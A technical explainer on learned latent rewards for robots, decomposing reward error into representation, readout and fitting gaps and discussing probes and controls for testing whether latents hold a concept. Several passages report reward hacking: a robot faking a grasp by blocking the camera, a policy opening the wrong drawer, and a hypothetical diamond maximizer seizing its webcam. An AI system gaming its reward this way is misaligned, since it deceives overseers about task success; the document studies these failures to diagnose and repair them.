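# How to tell a missing concept from a badly fitted reward in learned reward functions

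## What is a latent reward, and what does it mean for one to lack a concept?

A latent reward is a reward that a machine-learning system computes from the internal vectors of a neural network. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, the reward is the number that training tries to increase. Systems that search through possible actions before moving use the same kind of number, often with its sign reversed and called a cost. Engineers used to write explicit rules for computing these numbers. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that must put a bowl on a plate. Its hand-written reward combines the distance to the target with a condition for success, which is that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. Each new task needs its own rule, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write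 one. A latent reward saves this work by using what a network has already learned from images or video.

When a latent reward goes wrong, the network's vectors may be unable to express what the designers meant, or they may express it perfectly well while the reward depends on something else in them.

### Observations, encoders and latents

A robot has no direct access to the state of the world. It receives observations, such as camera frames and joint angles, which usually leave something out. An encoder is a network that turns one or more recent observations into a latent, which is a vector, or often a grid of vectors, that later parts of the system use in place of the observations. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, and warns against confusing the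 latent $z_t$ with the environment's true state $s_t$. The network constructs the latent from sensor data, and latents and states need not match one to one.

A learned world model predicts the next latent from the current latent and a proposed action. Chaining these predictions gives a rollout, which simulates a plan without carrying it out. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) describes world models as internal simulators. Their main practical attraction, according to Oh, is that the system learns once how its environment behaves, and engineers can then set it a new task by supplying a new reward.

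Encoders discard information by design. Leaves moving outside the window, for example, don't matter for picking up a cup. But what counts as irrelevant depends on the objective used to train the encoder, which is often prediction or reconstruction rather than any particular reward. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that maps every input to the same constant vector, which makes the next latent perfectly predictable but is useless for making decisions. Milder cases are harder to notice. Kim argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) that a latent can support accurate forecasts of future observations while lacking distinctions that affect the reward. A world model that predicts well may therefore still be a poor basis for a reward.

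### Three ways to put a reward on latents

The most direct way is to train a reward head, a small network that takes latents as input and outputs a predicted reward. Engineers fit it to examples whose rewards they already have. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did this in Dreamer 4, a system that plays Minecraft. They trained a world model on video, then added a reward head and fitted it to the rewards in a fixed dataset. Finally, they improved the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) on rollouts from the world model, with the head supplying every reward. The policy never played the real game in that phase, yet it learned to obtain diamonds, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. This method can therefore work very well, but the head's output is the policy's only measure of success.

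Distance to a goal latent needs no reward training at all. The operator supplies a picture of the finished task, the encoder turns it into a goal latent $z_g$, and the cost of a plan is the distance between $z_g$ and the latent that the world model predicts for the end of the plan. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this to a robot arm, with a world model that learned from about 62 hours of robot video without any labels for task or success. The planner samples action sequences, favours those whose predicted end lies nearest the goal, executes one action and plans again. Its measure is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers:

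$$\mathcal{E} = \lVert \hat{z}_{T} - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{z}_T$ is the predicted latent after $T$ steps. One 256-by-256 camera frame becomes a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 in all, which is more than the frame contains. The sum weights every number equally, whether it reflects the cup or the tablecloth.

The remaining method scores a picture against a sentence. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose joint training on captioned pictures places matching images and sentences close together in a shared latent space. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a simulated humanoid from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two latents:

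$$R = \frac{z_{\text{text}} \cdot z_{\text{image}}}{\lVert z_{\text{text}} \rVert \, \lVert z_{\text{image}} \rVert}$$

The success rate was 100% on five tasks, including kneeling and the splits, but zero on standing on one leg and crossing the arms. *MARVL* (2026) still describes this score as a common choice in robotics.

All three rewards are readouts, functions that map latents to a number. So any readout gives the same reward to two situations that produce the same latent.

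### The diamond maximizer

The underlying worry predates these systems. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to a goal defined in terms of the things in an agent's model of the world, its ontology, when the agent replaces that model. An agent that understands classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its new model is a quantum one that makes no reference to atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc also noted that a programmer who assigns values by hand must be able to read the ontology, which is likely if the programmer designed it but much less likely if the agent learned it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed writing the goal as a set of specifications to match with objects in the learned model once it existed, but the matching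 still has to be done.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the deliberately simple example of building a machine with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, so the difficulty doesn't come from vague human values. The designers might be wrong about what carbon ultimately consists of. Or they might know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the machine's model, because the model is a mass of computation that the machine developed by itself and nothing in it is labeled "carbon". The ontology identification problem is how to locate the goal despite these obstacles.

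Arbital argues against defining the goal on the machine's inputs instead, even though a programmer understands what a webcam outputs, because a machine rewarded for pictures of diamonds will take control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. Human judges have a similar weakness. *The Pointers Problem* notes that people asked to rank possible worlds can only look at images or descriptions of them, though they care about many things these leave out.

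Arbital's discussion of the classic problem mostly assumes that the machine's model is rich enough to contain diamonds somewhere, and focuses on how to find them. With a trained encoder, whether the model contains the concept at all is also an open question. *Natural Latents* gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's latents are guaranteed to be a function of another's, so that translation between the two is possible, but one has to check whether a particular network meets those conditions.

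### One failure, two robots

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human judgments. Evaluators watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and an algorithm fitted a reward to their choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot that was supposed to grasp objects put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. In that case the evaluators were fooled as well, so the reward learned from wrong labels, and the researchers dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. (Getting at what a network's internals register when human judges cannot supply the right answer is a problem in its own right, known as eliciting latent knowledge.)

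Now suppose the labels are right, because someone checked whether the hand was really holding the object in each training clip. The reward is a head on the latents of a frozen encoder, one whose weights stay fixed. After training, the robot hovers its hand in front of the object and gets a high reward. This could happen in two ways.

The encoder may give the real grasp and the fake one the same latent. The camera angle might hide the gap between hand and object, or the gap might show only as a thin shadow, which the encoder drops because its training never depended on such shadows. In either case, the latents lack the concept of holding, at least for these scenes, and no head could score the two grasps differently.

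Alternatively, the encoding preserves the shadow, so the two latents differ. But whenever the hand covered the object in the training clips, the hand was also holding it. Covering was easier to read from the latents than holding and matched every label, so the head learned to reward covering.

From the outside nothing separates these robots. They make the same movement and fail at the same task, and their reward curves could coincide.

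Current systems fail in much this way. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots, giving the full five points to a clip that ends with a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. They found that general-purpose vision-language models detect the loss of progress after a dropped object far better than after a placement in the wrong spot, which looks like progress until somebody checks it against the instruction. They conclude that moment-to-moment scores follow the appearance of progress. This seems right, but it fits both of the robots above, since the benchmark examines only the models' outputs, not their latents. None of the 27 models could indicate that it had too little evidence to judge. When the camera view hid the decisive part of the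 scene, five models with separate inputs for several cameras recovered the missing information once they received the other views, which suggests that for them it had been lost before any reward was computed.

### Why the repair depends on the answer

If the latents don't distinguish the real grasp from the fake one, the robot needs a different or retrained encoder, or another camera if the image never showed the gap. If the latents do distinguish them, the encoder can stay, and the reward needs better data or a better fit. Choosing the wrong fix can waste compute on retraining a large encoder, or work on collecting labels that cannot help.

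Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, show how much a better-fitted cost can improve planning on its own. In their DotWall environment, a ball must reach a goal that may be in another room, connected by a doorway. A planner that used plain distance between latents favoured positions just across the wall from the goal, which look similar to it but are far from it by any route the ball can take. The researchers left the encoder and world model unchanged and added a small network that transforms latents only when computing the cost. They trained it largely on the order of events in successful runs, assuming that later moments tend to be closer to the goal. Over 50 matched trials, success rose from 54% to 98%, and from 6 to 24 out of 25 when the goal was in the other room. Because only the cost changed, the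 latents must already have contained the information the planner needed. However, DotWall is a very simple world, and a ball's position is about the easiest thing for an image encoder to preserve.

Manipulation tasks are harder. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026), a planner guided by distance between latents solved none of six tasks in which a robot arm had to move an object. A learned measure of progress raised average success to 68%, but only when the planner predicted outcomes with an exact simulator. When it used the learned world model instead, success fell to nearly zero, because the predicted latents did not resolve the fine detail of contact between hand and object. Refitting the progress measure would not have corrected those predictions.

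### Ordinary error and distribution shift

Much of what goes wrong with a learned reward is common throughout machine learning and has standard names. The training distribution is the range of situations that the training examples come from, together with how often each kind occurs. Generalization error is a fitted model's error on new examples. Some of it is to be expected even when the new examples come from the training distribution, because any training set is finite. Distribution shift means that the situations in use differ from those in training, which can make errors much larger.

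Rocamonde and colleagues found a clear case of shift in MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The usual drawing is very bare, and they could not train a successful agent on CLIP's reward until they gave the hill and the car realistic textures. After that, most of their settings succeeded every time. They attributed this to CLIP's training on more realistic pictures. Even with the bare drawing, the reward peaked in roughly the right place, so the latents must have varied with the car's position. The failure therefore doesn't show that the latents lacked the concept of a car on a hilltop. The humanoid results are harder to interpret. Agents learned those tasks only with the largest available CLIP model. This looks like the effect of a better representation, but a larger CLIP may also align its sentences better with its pictures, and success rates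 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Training on a reward also causes distribution shift, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including situations that were rare in the data. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot policy trained with a learned visual reward to open a drawer. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success but not the share of wrong-drawer attempts. Under the learned reward, most failures scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher, so training produced more of it.

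The same would happen to both grasping robots. Their training clips contained no hovering hands, so either reward could score almost perfectly on further clips from the same source, and problems would appear only once the policy discovered hovering. Suppose the engineers then film some hovering hands, label them correctly and refit the head. If the latents distinguish holding from hovering, the error can fall as far as the data and the fitting allow. If the latents merge them, the head receives the same latent labelled "holding" in some clips and "not holding" in others, and the best it can do is output a score in between. More clips only make that in-between score more precise. The remaining error, which no function of the latents can remove, is a representation gap.

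## How can a missing concept be told apart from a bad fit in exact terms?

Correctly labelled clips of hovering hands can repair one of the two grasping robots but not the other, and this difference leads to an exact definition. The reward's avoidable error in deployment is the sum of three parts: how far the error would fall if the engineers found the best fit, how much further it would fall if they could also use any kind of head, and how much further still if the latents left nothing out.

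### Three gaps

The calculation starts from a loss, which measures how wrong a single score is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong score and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of scenes that the reward scores incorrectly. This average is taken over the deployment distribution, which describes the situations in which the system will rely on the reward and how often each occurs. The calculation also needs a readout class $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions the head can compute as its weights change, such as all linear functions of the latents.

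Let $E(\hat g)$ be the average loss of the fitted reward $\hat g$. Let $E_{\mathcal V}$ be the lowest average loss of any function in the readout class, $E_Z$ the lowest of any function of the latents whatsoever, and $E^*$ the lowest that anyone could reach with full knowledge of the situation. Then

$$E(\hat g) - E^* \;=\; \underbrace{(E_Z - E^*)}_{\text{representation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(E_{\mathcal V} - E_Z)}_{\text{readout gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(E(\hat g) - E_{\mathcal V})}_{\text{fitting gap}}$$

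The middle terms cancel, so the gaps sum to the excess error on the left. No gap can be negative, because each step from $E^*$ to $E(\hat g)$ narrows the choice of functions. For the grasping robots, $E^*$ is zero because a hand either holds an object or doesn't.

A representation gap is an ontology mismatch in the strict sense, because the right reward depends on something the latents do not encode. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) measures this gap from $E_X$, the lowest loss that any function of the raw observations could reach. Full knowledge of the situation is a stricter baseline, since the gap then also includes what the sensors missed. A new encoder can close at most $E_Z - E_X$ of that larger gap, where $E_Z$ is the lowest loss that any function of the latents could reach, and closing the rest requires another sensor.

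A fixed formula, such as distance to a goal latent, is a readout class with a single member. It has no fitting gap, so any error beyond the representation gap is a readout gap. The DotWall planner that favoured positions just across the wall had this problem. Replacing the formula with a trained cost, which in effect enlarges the class, fixed it.

Two published decompositions are similar to this one, but each merges a different pair of gaps. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) split the error of an encoder and a linear probe into four parts, which they measure for 169 image encoders. One part, usability, compares the best linear probe on a pretrained encoder with the best result that the same architecture could reach on the task. It therefore combines information that the encoder has lost with information that a linear probe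 cannot reach. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) divide the error on shifted data into the predictive information that the encoder discards and the error of the head on the latents. The head's error includes both the readout gap and the fitting gap.

The encoder also influences the fitting gap. Dubois and colleagues compared two encoders whose linear probes reached 76% and 74% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, when trained on all the labels. With only three labelled images per class, the first encoder's probe reached 37% and the second's reached 63%. The second encoder arranged its latents so that a probe could learn more from a few examples. So if a reward improves after a change of encoder, that alone doesn't prove the old latents lacked a concept.

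### What an encoder may merge

The latents are sufficient when the representation gap is zero. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) defines sufficiency relative to a distribution and a loss. Some head, of any form, must be able to give the best possible answer from the latents alone. A grasp from the left and a grasp from the right can therefore share a latent because they deserve the same reward, and the latents become insufficient only if they merge situations that need different rewards.

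In reinforcement learning, state aliasing means that an encoder gives two states the same latent. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, show that an encoder can alias states that call for different actions and still do perfectly on its training objective. One common objective makes successive latents as informative about each other as possible but ignores actions. In a toy world with four states, merging two states that call for different actions did not lower the encoder's score on this objective, but planning with the merged states earned only 0.5 out of a possible 1.0. They also prove that an objective that includes the action preserves enough information for every reward function. However, the proof assumes that the encoder receives the full state and that the data cover every state, and a robot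 with one camera satisfies neither condition.

Their analysis of a third objective separates the reward from the policy. Two states can have the same immediate reward but lead to different places, so the right action differs between them. Latents that merge these states have no representation gap for the reward, but no policy that uses only those latents can be optimal. The three gaps miss this problem because they measure only whether the reward is right.

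### Why further processing cannot help

If engineers add a network $t$ that transforms the latents before a head $c$ scores them, the combination $c(t(z))$ is still a function of $z$, and $E_Z$ is already the lowest loss among all functions of $z$. The added network may well shrink the readout gap, but it cannot shrink the representation gap. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which applies equally to extra layers, better distance formulas and rollouts that a world model computes from the latents.

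The argument covers only what the system computes from the latents the reward receives. A second camera or a memory of earlier latents adds new information. For example, a hovering hand may produce the same latent as a holding hand at one moment, but a second later the hovering hand has moved and the object has not.

If the reward is a probability, there is an exact formula for what the encoder loses. Log loss penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Under this loss, as Sevetlidis shows from a standard identity,

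$$E_Z - E_X = I(Y; X \mid Z)$$

where $Y$ is the correct label, $X$ the observation and $Z$ the latent. The right-hand side is the information about the label that the observation contains and the latent lacks.

### A worked example

Let $D = 1$ when the hand holds the object, and let $C = 1$ when the camera shows the hand covering it. The designers want to reward $D$. A touch sensor in the gripper registers $D$, so the observations as a whole settle the question. Both variables are 1 half the time. In the training clips they always agree. In deployment they agree only 60% of the time:

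| | $D = 0$ (not holding) | $D = 1$ (holding) |
|---|---|---|
| $C = 0$ (not covering) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $C = 1$ (covering) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A reward based on $C$ is never wrong in training. In deployment it is wrong in the two cells where the variables differ, so its error is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. Suppose the head is a linear threshold, which gives reward when a weighted sum of the latents exceeds some value. Three different encoders could then produce this same reward and error.

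If the latents keep only $C$, they amount to a single binary latent, which allows four functions. Outputting $C$ gives an error of 0.4, outputting its opposite gives 0.6, and either constant gives 0.5, so $E_Z = 0.4$. A linear threshold can express all four, so $E_{\mathcal V} = 0.4$ too, and the fitted reward already achieves this error. The gaps are 0.4, 0 and 0.

**With latents $(C, D)$**, a linear threshold on $D$ makes no errors, so $E_Z = E_{\mathcal V} = 0$. The fitted reward still uses $C$, so the gaps are 0, 0 and 0.4. Both variables fit the training labels perfectly, and a difference in scale is enough to make the fit favor $C$. Suppose the encoder writes $C$ as $\pm 2$ and $D$ as $\pm 1$. The training clips then map to only two points, $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The maximum-margin linear head weights the coordinates two to one, so its score is $2(\pm 2) + 1(\pm 1)$. The first term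 always outweighs the second, so the head follows $C$ whenever the two variables disagree.

**Latents $(C, C \text{ xor } D)$.** The second latent is 1 when $C$ and $D$ differ and 0 when they agree. Together the two latents determine $D$, so $E_Z = 0$. The hand is holding the object at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ but not at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. No straight line separates these pairs, so a linear threshold must get at least one point wrong. The least likely points are the two where the second latent is 1, each with probability 0.2. A head that gives reward when either latent is 1 errs only at $(1, 1)$, so $E_{\mathcal V} = 0.2$. In training the second latent was always 0, so the data did not lead the head to put weight on it. The fitted reward therefore depends only on $C$ and errs 0.4 of the time. The gaps are 0, 0.2 and 0.2.

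### What a probe and a refit would find

The engineers now collect many scenes from deployment and label each one with $D$. They use the labelled scenes to train probes on the frozen latents and to refit the linear head. They fit all the linear models by logistic regression, which minimises log loss.

| Latents | Gaps (representation, readout, fitting) | Linear probe, accuracy | Flexible probe, accuracy | Refitted linear head, error |
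|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 0.4, 0, 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.4 |
| $(C, D)$ | 0, 0, 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| $(C, C \text{ xor } D)$ | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |

In the last row, the best linear threshold has an error rate of only 0.2, but the refit doesn't produce it. Swapping 0 and 1 in both $C$ and $D$ leaves the collection of scenes unchanged, and because of this symmetry the best logistic fit gives the second latent a weight of exactly zero. To reach 0.2, the engineers would have to minimise the number of errors directly, which is easy with four points but computationally intractable in general. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, construct far worse cases, in which one threshold misclassifies a tiny share of the points while the minimiser of a standard loss misclassifies nearly all of them. A fitting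 gap can therefore remain no matter how much correctly labelled data is used.

With only the linear results, an engineer could not distinguish the first row from the third, and might retrain a large encoder when a head with one hidden layer would have fixed the reward. According to Sevetlidis, a probe can fail because the information is absent, the probe is too weak, the sample is too small, or the optimisation was unsuccessful. Success is easier to interpret, because if a probe reaches an error of 0.05 on fresh deployment scenes, then $E_Z$ is at most about 0.05, whatever the reward head does. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) applies the same reasoning by comparing a classifier with a new linear probe on the classifier's frozen features. If the probe succeeds where the classifier fails, the features still hold the information and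 the original head isn't using it well.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, measured whether image classifiers fail on unfamiliar kinds of images because of the wrong features or because of a poor predictor on good features. They trained a network on several kinds of images, froze its features and refitted only the last linear layer, adding labelled images of the unfamiliar kind. Accuracy rose about 10 to 15 percentage points above the best methods that lacked those labelled images. It usually came close to that of a network trained end to end on the same data, though a gap of about 5 points remained on a few kinds of images. Most of the failure in these tests was therefore a fitting gap. The result depended on the first round of training, since the same refit did not reliably work on features without it.

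### Data in which the concept and its stand-in always agree

Every useful entry in the table depends on scenes in which covering occurs without holding, or holding without covering. On the original training clips, a probe for $D$ scores 100% with all three encoders. Each encoder produces only two latents on those clips, one always labelled "holding" and the other always "not holding", so any probe that separates the two points scores 100%. The score is also 100% on held-out clips from the same source.

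A probe trained on such clips may also repeat the reward's mistake. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider latents in which some coordinates carry the concept and others a correlate. They assume that a linear probe could reach perfect accuracy using the concept's coordinates alone. They prove that a widest-margin probe still puts weight on the correlate if the correlate also separates the hardest examples, because using both widens the margin. With the latents $(\pm 2, \pm 1)$ above, the probe for holding would be identical to the faulty reward. Its 100% accuracy would show only that something in the latents predicts the label on those clips, which was already known.

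Measuring lost information on the training clips fails in the same way. Latents that keep only $C$ lose no information about $D$ in training, because $C$ determines $D$ there, but they lose 0.97 bits out of 1 in deployment. Federici and colleagues point out that reducing information loss in training usually reduces it in deployment too, since the same features tend to be informative in both, but this can't be relied on when the training data contain a perfect correlation.

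The pattern of failures in deployment also helps tell the two apart. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a drop in performance into a part due to changed frequencies of the features and a part due to a changed relation between features and labels. In the example, this division separates the first encoder from the other two. The first encoder's latents keep only $C$, so deployment produces no new latents. But "covering" meant "holding" every time in training and means it only 60% of the time in deployment, so the whole drop of 0.4 comes from the changed relation. With the other two encoders, the latents seen in training keep the same relation to the labels, and all the errors fall on latents that never occurred in training. Real latents are long vectors that hardly ever repeat exactly, so in practice somebody has to decide which ones count as the same.

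### Encoding, decodability and use

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines three things it can mean for latents to "contain" a concept, originally to audit a drone benchmark. Latents encode a concept if their mutual information with it exceeds some small positive amount. A readout class decodes the concept if some function in the class recovers it from the latents to within a stated tolerance. A system uses the concept if an intervention that changes the concept changes the system's output. A concept can be encoded without being decodable by a given readout class, and it can be decodable without being used.

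To see the first point, suppose that a robot moves a drawer by $M$ centimetres, where $M$ is $-2$, $-1$, $1$ or $2$ with equal probability and positive numbers mean outwards. The latent stores only $M^2$, which is 1 or 4. It carries one of the two bits needed to specify $M$, so it certainly encodes $M$. But it leaves outwards and inwards equally likely, so no function of it can guess the direction better than a coin toss. Measured by squared error, the best estimate of $M$ is always zero, just as it would be without the latent. (Su and Zhang use a normally distributed $M$ and its square. Their point about the lost sign is sound, but the finite mutual information they give is not: the square fixes the size of $M$ exactly, and for a continuous variable that makes the mutual information infinite.)

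Whether one bit is enough depends on the reward. If the designers want the drawer disturbed as little as possible, only the distance matters and the representation gap is zero. If they want it open, the gap is 0.5, the maximum for a balanced yes-or-no question. In the camera example, $C$ carries about 0.03 bits about $D$ in deployment, so it encodes holding by Su and Zhang's definition unless the threshold is higher. A sensitive statistical test would detect the relation, but a reward built on it would still be wrong 40% of the time.

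With the latents $(C, D)$, the concept of holding can be decoded but the reward doesn't use it. A linear probe recovers holding perfectly from deployment scenes, yet opening the hand slightly while it still covers the object leaves the reward unchanged. If the intervention also moved the hand off the object, $C$ would change and so would the reward, and the reward would count as using $D$ under Su and Zhang's definition. A test for this failure therefore has to change the concept and keep its stand-in fixed.

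### Information that a given head can use

Decodability depends on the readout class, and information theory has a version that does too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with intercepted messages in code. In principle these contain everything about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but in practice a reader learns almost nothing. Their measure, $\mathcal V$-information, compares the best predictions that a limited class of functions can make with and without the data:

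$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest average log loss that a function in $\mathcal V$ can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest achievable without $Z$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, the measure equals ordinary mutual information.

The latents $(C, C \text{ xor } D)$ carry one full bit about $D$, but a linear head with a logistic output can use only about 0.03 bits of it, no more than if the latents contained $C$ alone. Computing $D$ from the latents first and giving it to the head as an input raises the usable information to one bit. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, a transformation of this kind creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

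Engineers need two probes to measure the readout gap: one with the same form as the reward head, to estimate what that head could extract, and a much more flexible one, to estimate how much information is there to extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue for the first kind in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, which studies language models. They built a probe with the same form as an attention head, the component that relates the words of a sentence to one another. They estimated that an English sentence holds 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical structure, and their probe extracted up to 28.0 of them from the model BERT. Yet none of BERT's own attention heads computed weights that closely resembled that structure. A matched probe therefore gives an upper limit on what a component uses, and the component may use much less.

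### What the verdict depends on

Whether latents lack a concept depends on the situations in which they are used. If they keep only $C$, and $C$ and $D$ are both still balanced and agree with probability $a$, the representation gap is the smaller of $a$ and $1 - a$. The gap is 0.4 at 60% agreement, 0.01 at 99%, and zero on the training clips. A claim that an encoder "has no concept of holding" therefore needs to specify the situations.

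Taking those situations from a badly behaved policy can be misleading. If the robot hovers in every attempt, then $C = 1$ and $D = 0$ throughout, and the constant answer "not holding" is always right. The representation gap is then zero, and the old reward's entire error, now 1, counts as a fitting gap. A refit would remove the error by assigning zero reward in every situation, and the robot could learn nothing from that reward. The test distribution has to include real grasps as well as fake ones that look like them.

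Whether latents keep enough information also depends on the loss. Sevetlidis built a case in which one part of the input determines the likelier label and another part determines how likely it is. Latents that kept only the first part matched the full input's 75% accuracy, but their log loss was 0.562, compared with 0.504 for the full input. The difference matched the information formula to within about 0.0001. Sevetlidis then trained an encoder to compress the input into a single number, using a loss that rewarded correct classification. With the encoder frozen, a new nonlinear head reached a log loss of 0.516 at best. Training the encoder further lowered the loss to 0.500, which shows that the input contained the missing information. A reward head that only has to sort grasps into likely and unlikely successes could work with the frozen latents, but a planner that has to choose between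 a fairly safe grasp and a very safe one would do worse with them.

An estimated gap is almost never exactly zero, so the designers have to state how much error they can accept. Even a representation gap of 0.01 may matter if it was measured on scenes that people recorded, where deceptive hovering is rare, because scenes that the latents cannot distinguish may become common once a policy trains on the reward.

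## Can a probe show that the latents contain the intended concept?

A probe can show that latents contain a concept if its test scenes separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it. Showing that a concept is missing is much harder, because a probe can fail for reasons unrelated to the latents. In the toy world of holding and covering, the engineers had perfect labels, as many scenes as they liked and only one correlate to control for. With a real encoder they have none of these, and most of the work in probing is ruling out other explanations for the score.

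### From a concept to a test score

The engineers start by labelling the concept, preferably using a sensor other than the camera, such as the touch sensor in the gripper. Su and Zhang show how wrong a label can be in their audit of AeroIntent, a benchmark for inferring a drone's intent from video. They wanted to probe for radial velocity, the speed at which the drone approaches or recedes. A value reconstructed from images and depth readings disagreed with the simulator's record about the direction of movement in 7 of 20 flight programs. Over 154 sequences the two correlated at only 0.35, so a probe trained on the reconstruction would have tested for a different quantity.

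Next, the engineers freeze the encoder and record its latents for every scene. These have to be the latents that the reward receives. Probing studies often try every layer of a network and report the best one, but a concept that a probe finds in an early layer may be gone by the layer that feeds the reward. (A concept found in a layer computed only from the reward's latents does count, since it must be in those latents too.)

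The choice of scenes matters most. A hand can hold an object, block the camera's view of it, do both, or do neither. The data need many examples of each case, including open hands hovering in front of objects and firm grasps filmed from the side. The engineers train a linear probe and a more flexible one, often a network with one hidden layer. They tune both on part of the training data and score them on scenes they didn't use for fitting or tuning.

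A stricter test leaves one combination out of training altogether. Suppose the probe trains on everything except hovering, and the engineers then test it on hovering alone. The three encoders of the toy world give different results:

- With latents $(C, D)$, a widest-margin linear probe gets hovering right. The training scenes now include grasps without covering, so putting weight on $C$ no longer widens the margin, and the probe relies on $D$ alone.
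- With $C$ alone, covering always meant holding in training, so the probe calls every hover a grasp.
- With $(C, C \text{ xor } D)$, any linear rule that fits the three training combinations must get the fourth wrong, although these latents determine holding exactly.

If the probe succeeds on a held-out combination, that is therefore strong evidence that the latents contain the concept. If it fails, the latents may lack the concept, or they may store it in a form that the probe generalizes incorrectly from the other three combinations. As before, training a flexible probe on all four combinations distinguishes these two cases.

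### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels, train the same probe again and score it against the true labels of the test scenes. The score should be at chance level, because the shuffled labels contain no information about the concept. If the score is higher, test data have probably leaked into the procedure, for example because somebody chose the best layer by its test score.

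Fully shuffled labels have no pattern, so they reveal little about a probe that succeeds by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control for this problem in language models. A probe that assigns words to parts of speech could succeed by remembering that "walk" is usually a verb, whatever the latents encode about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the recipe. The researcher draws a random part of speech for each distinct word, then relabels the whole corpus accordingly, so that "walk" carries the same arbitrary tag everywhere. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising words. Selectivity compares the two results:

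$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes predicted parts of speech as accurately as multi-layer probes and were more selective. For the gripper, a control task would give each object a random label to test whether the probe can memorise arbitrary pairings such as "red mug means holding".

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but is always one or the other in a control task. It also objects that the best solution to a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe by running the control task on a language model with random weights. Accuracy dropped substantially, so it also depends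 on the latents. Low selectivity may simply mean that the latents identify individual words, or individual mugs, very clearly.

High selectivity does not show that the latents encode the intended property when that property has a close correlate. Giving each object a random label breaks the link with covering as thoroughly as the link with holding, so a probe that reads only covering would also look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in such cases when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the latents genuinely encode the property.

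*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better control for a known correlate. Its probes predict success from the hidden states of language models. Success is more common at some positions in the sequence than at others, so a probe could do well by inferring the position. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control, with average AUROC margins of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models. AUROC is the chance that a random success scores above a random failure. For the gripper, the engineers would shuffle the holding labels among the covering scenes, and separately among the others. A probe that detects only covering would score no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

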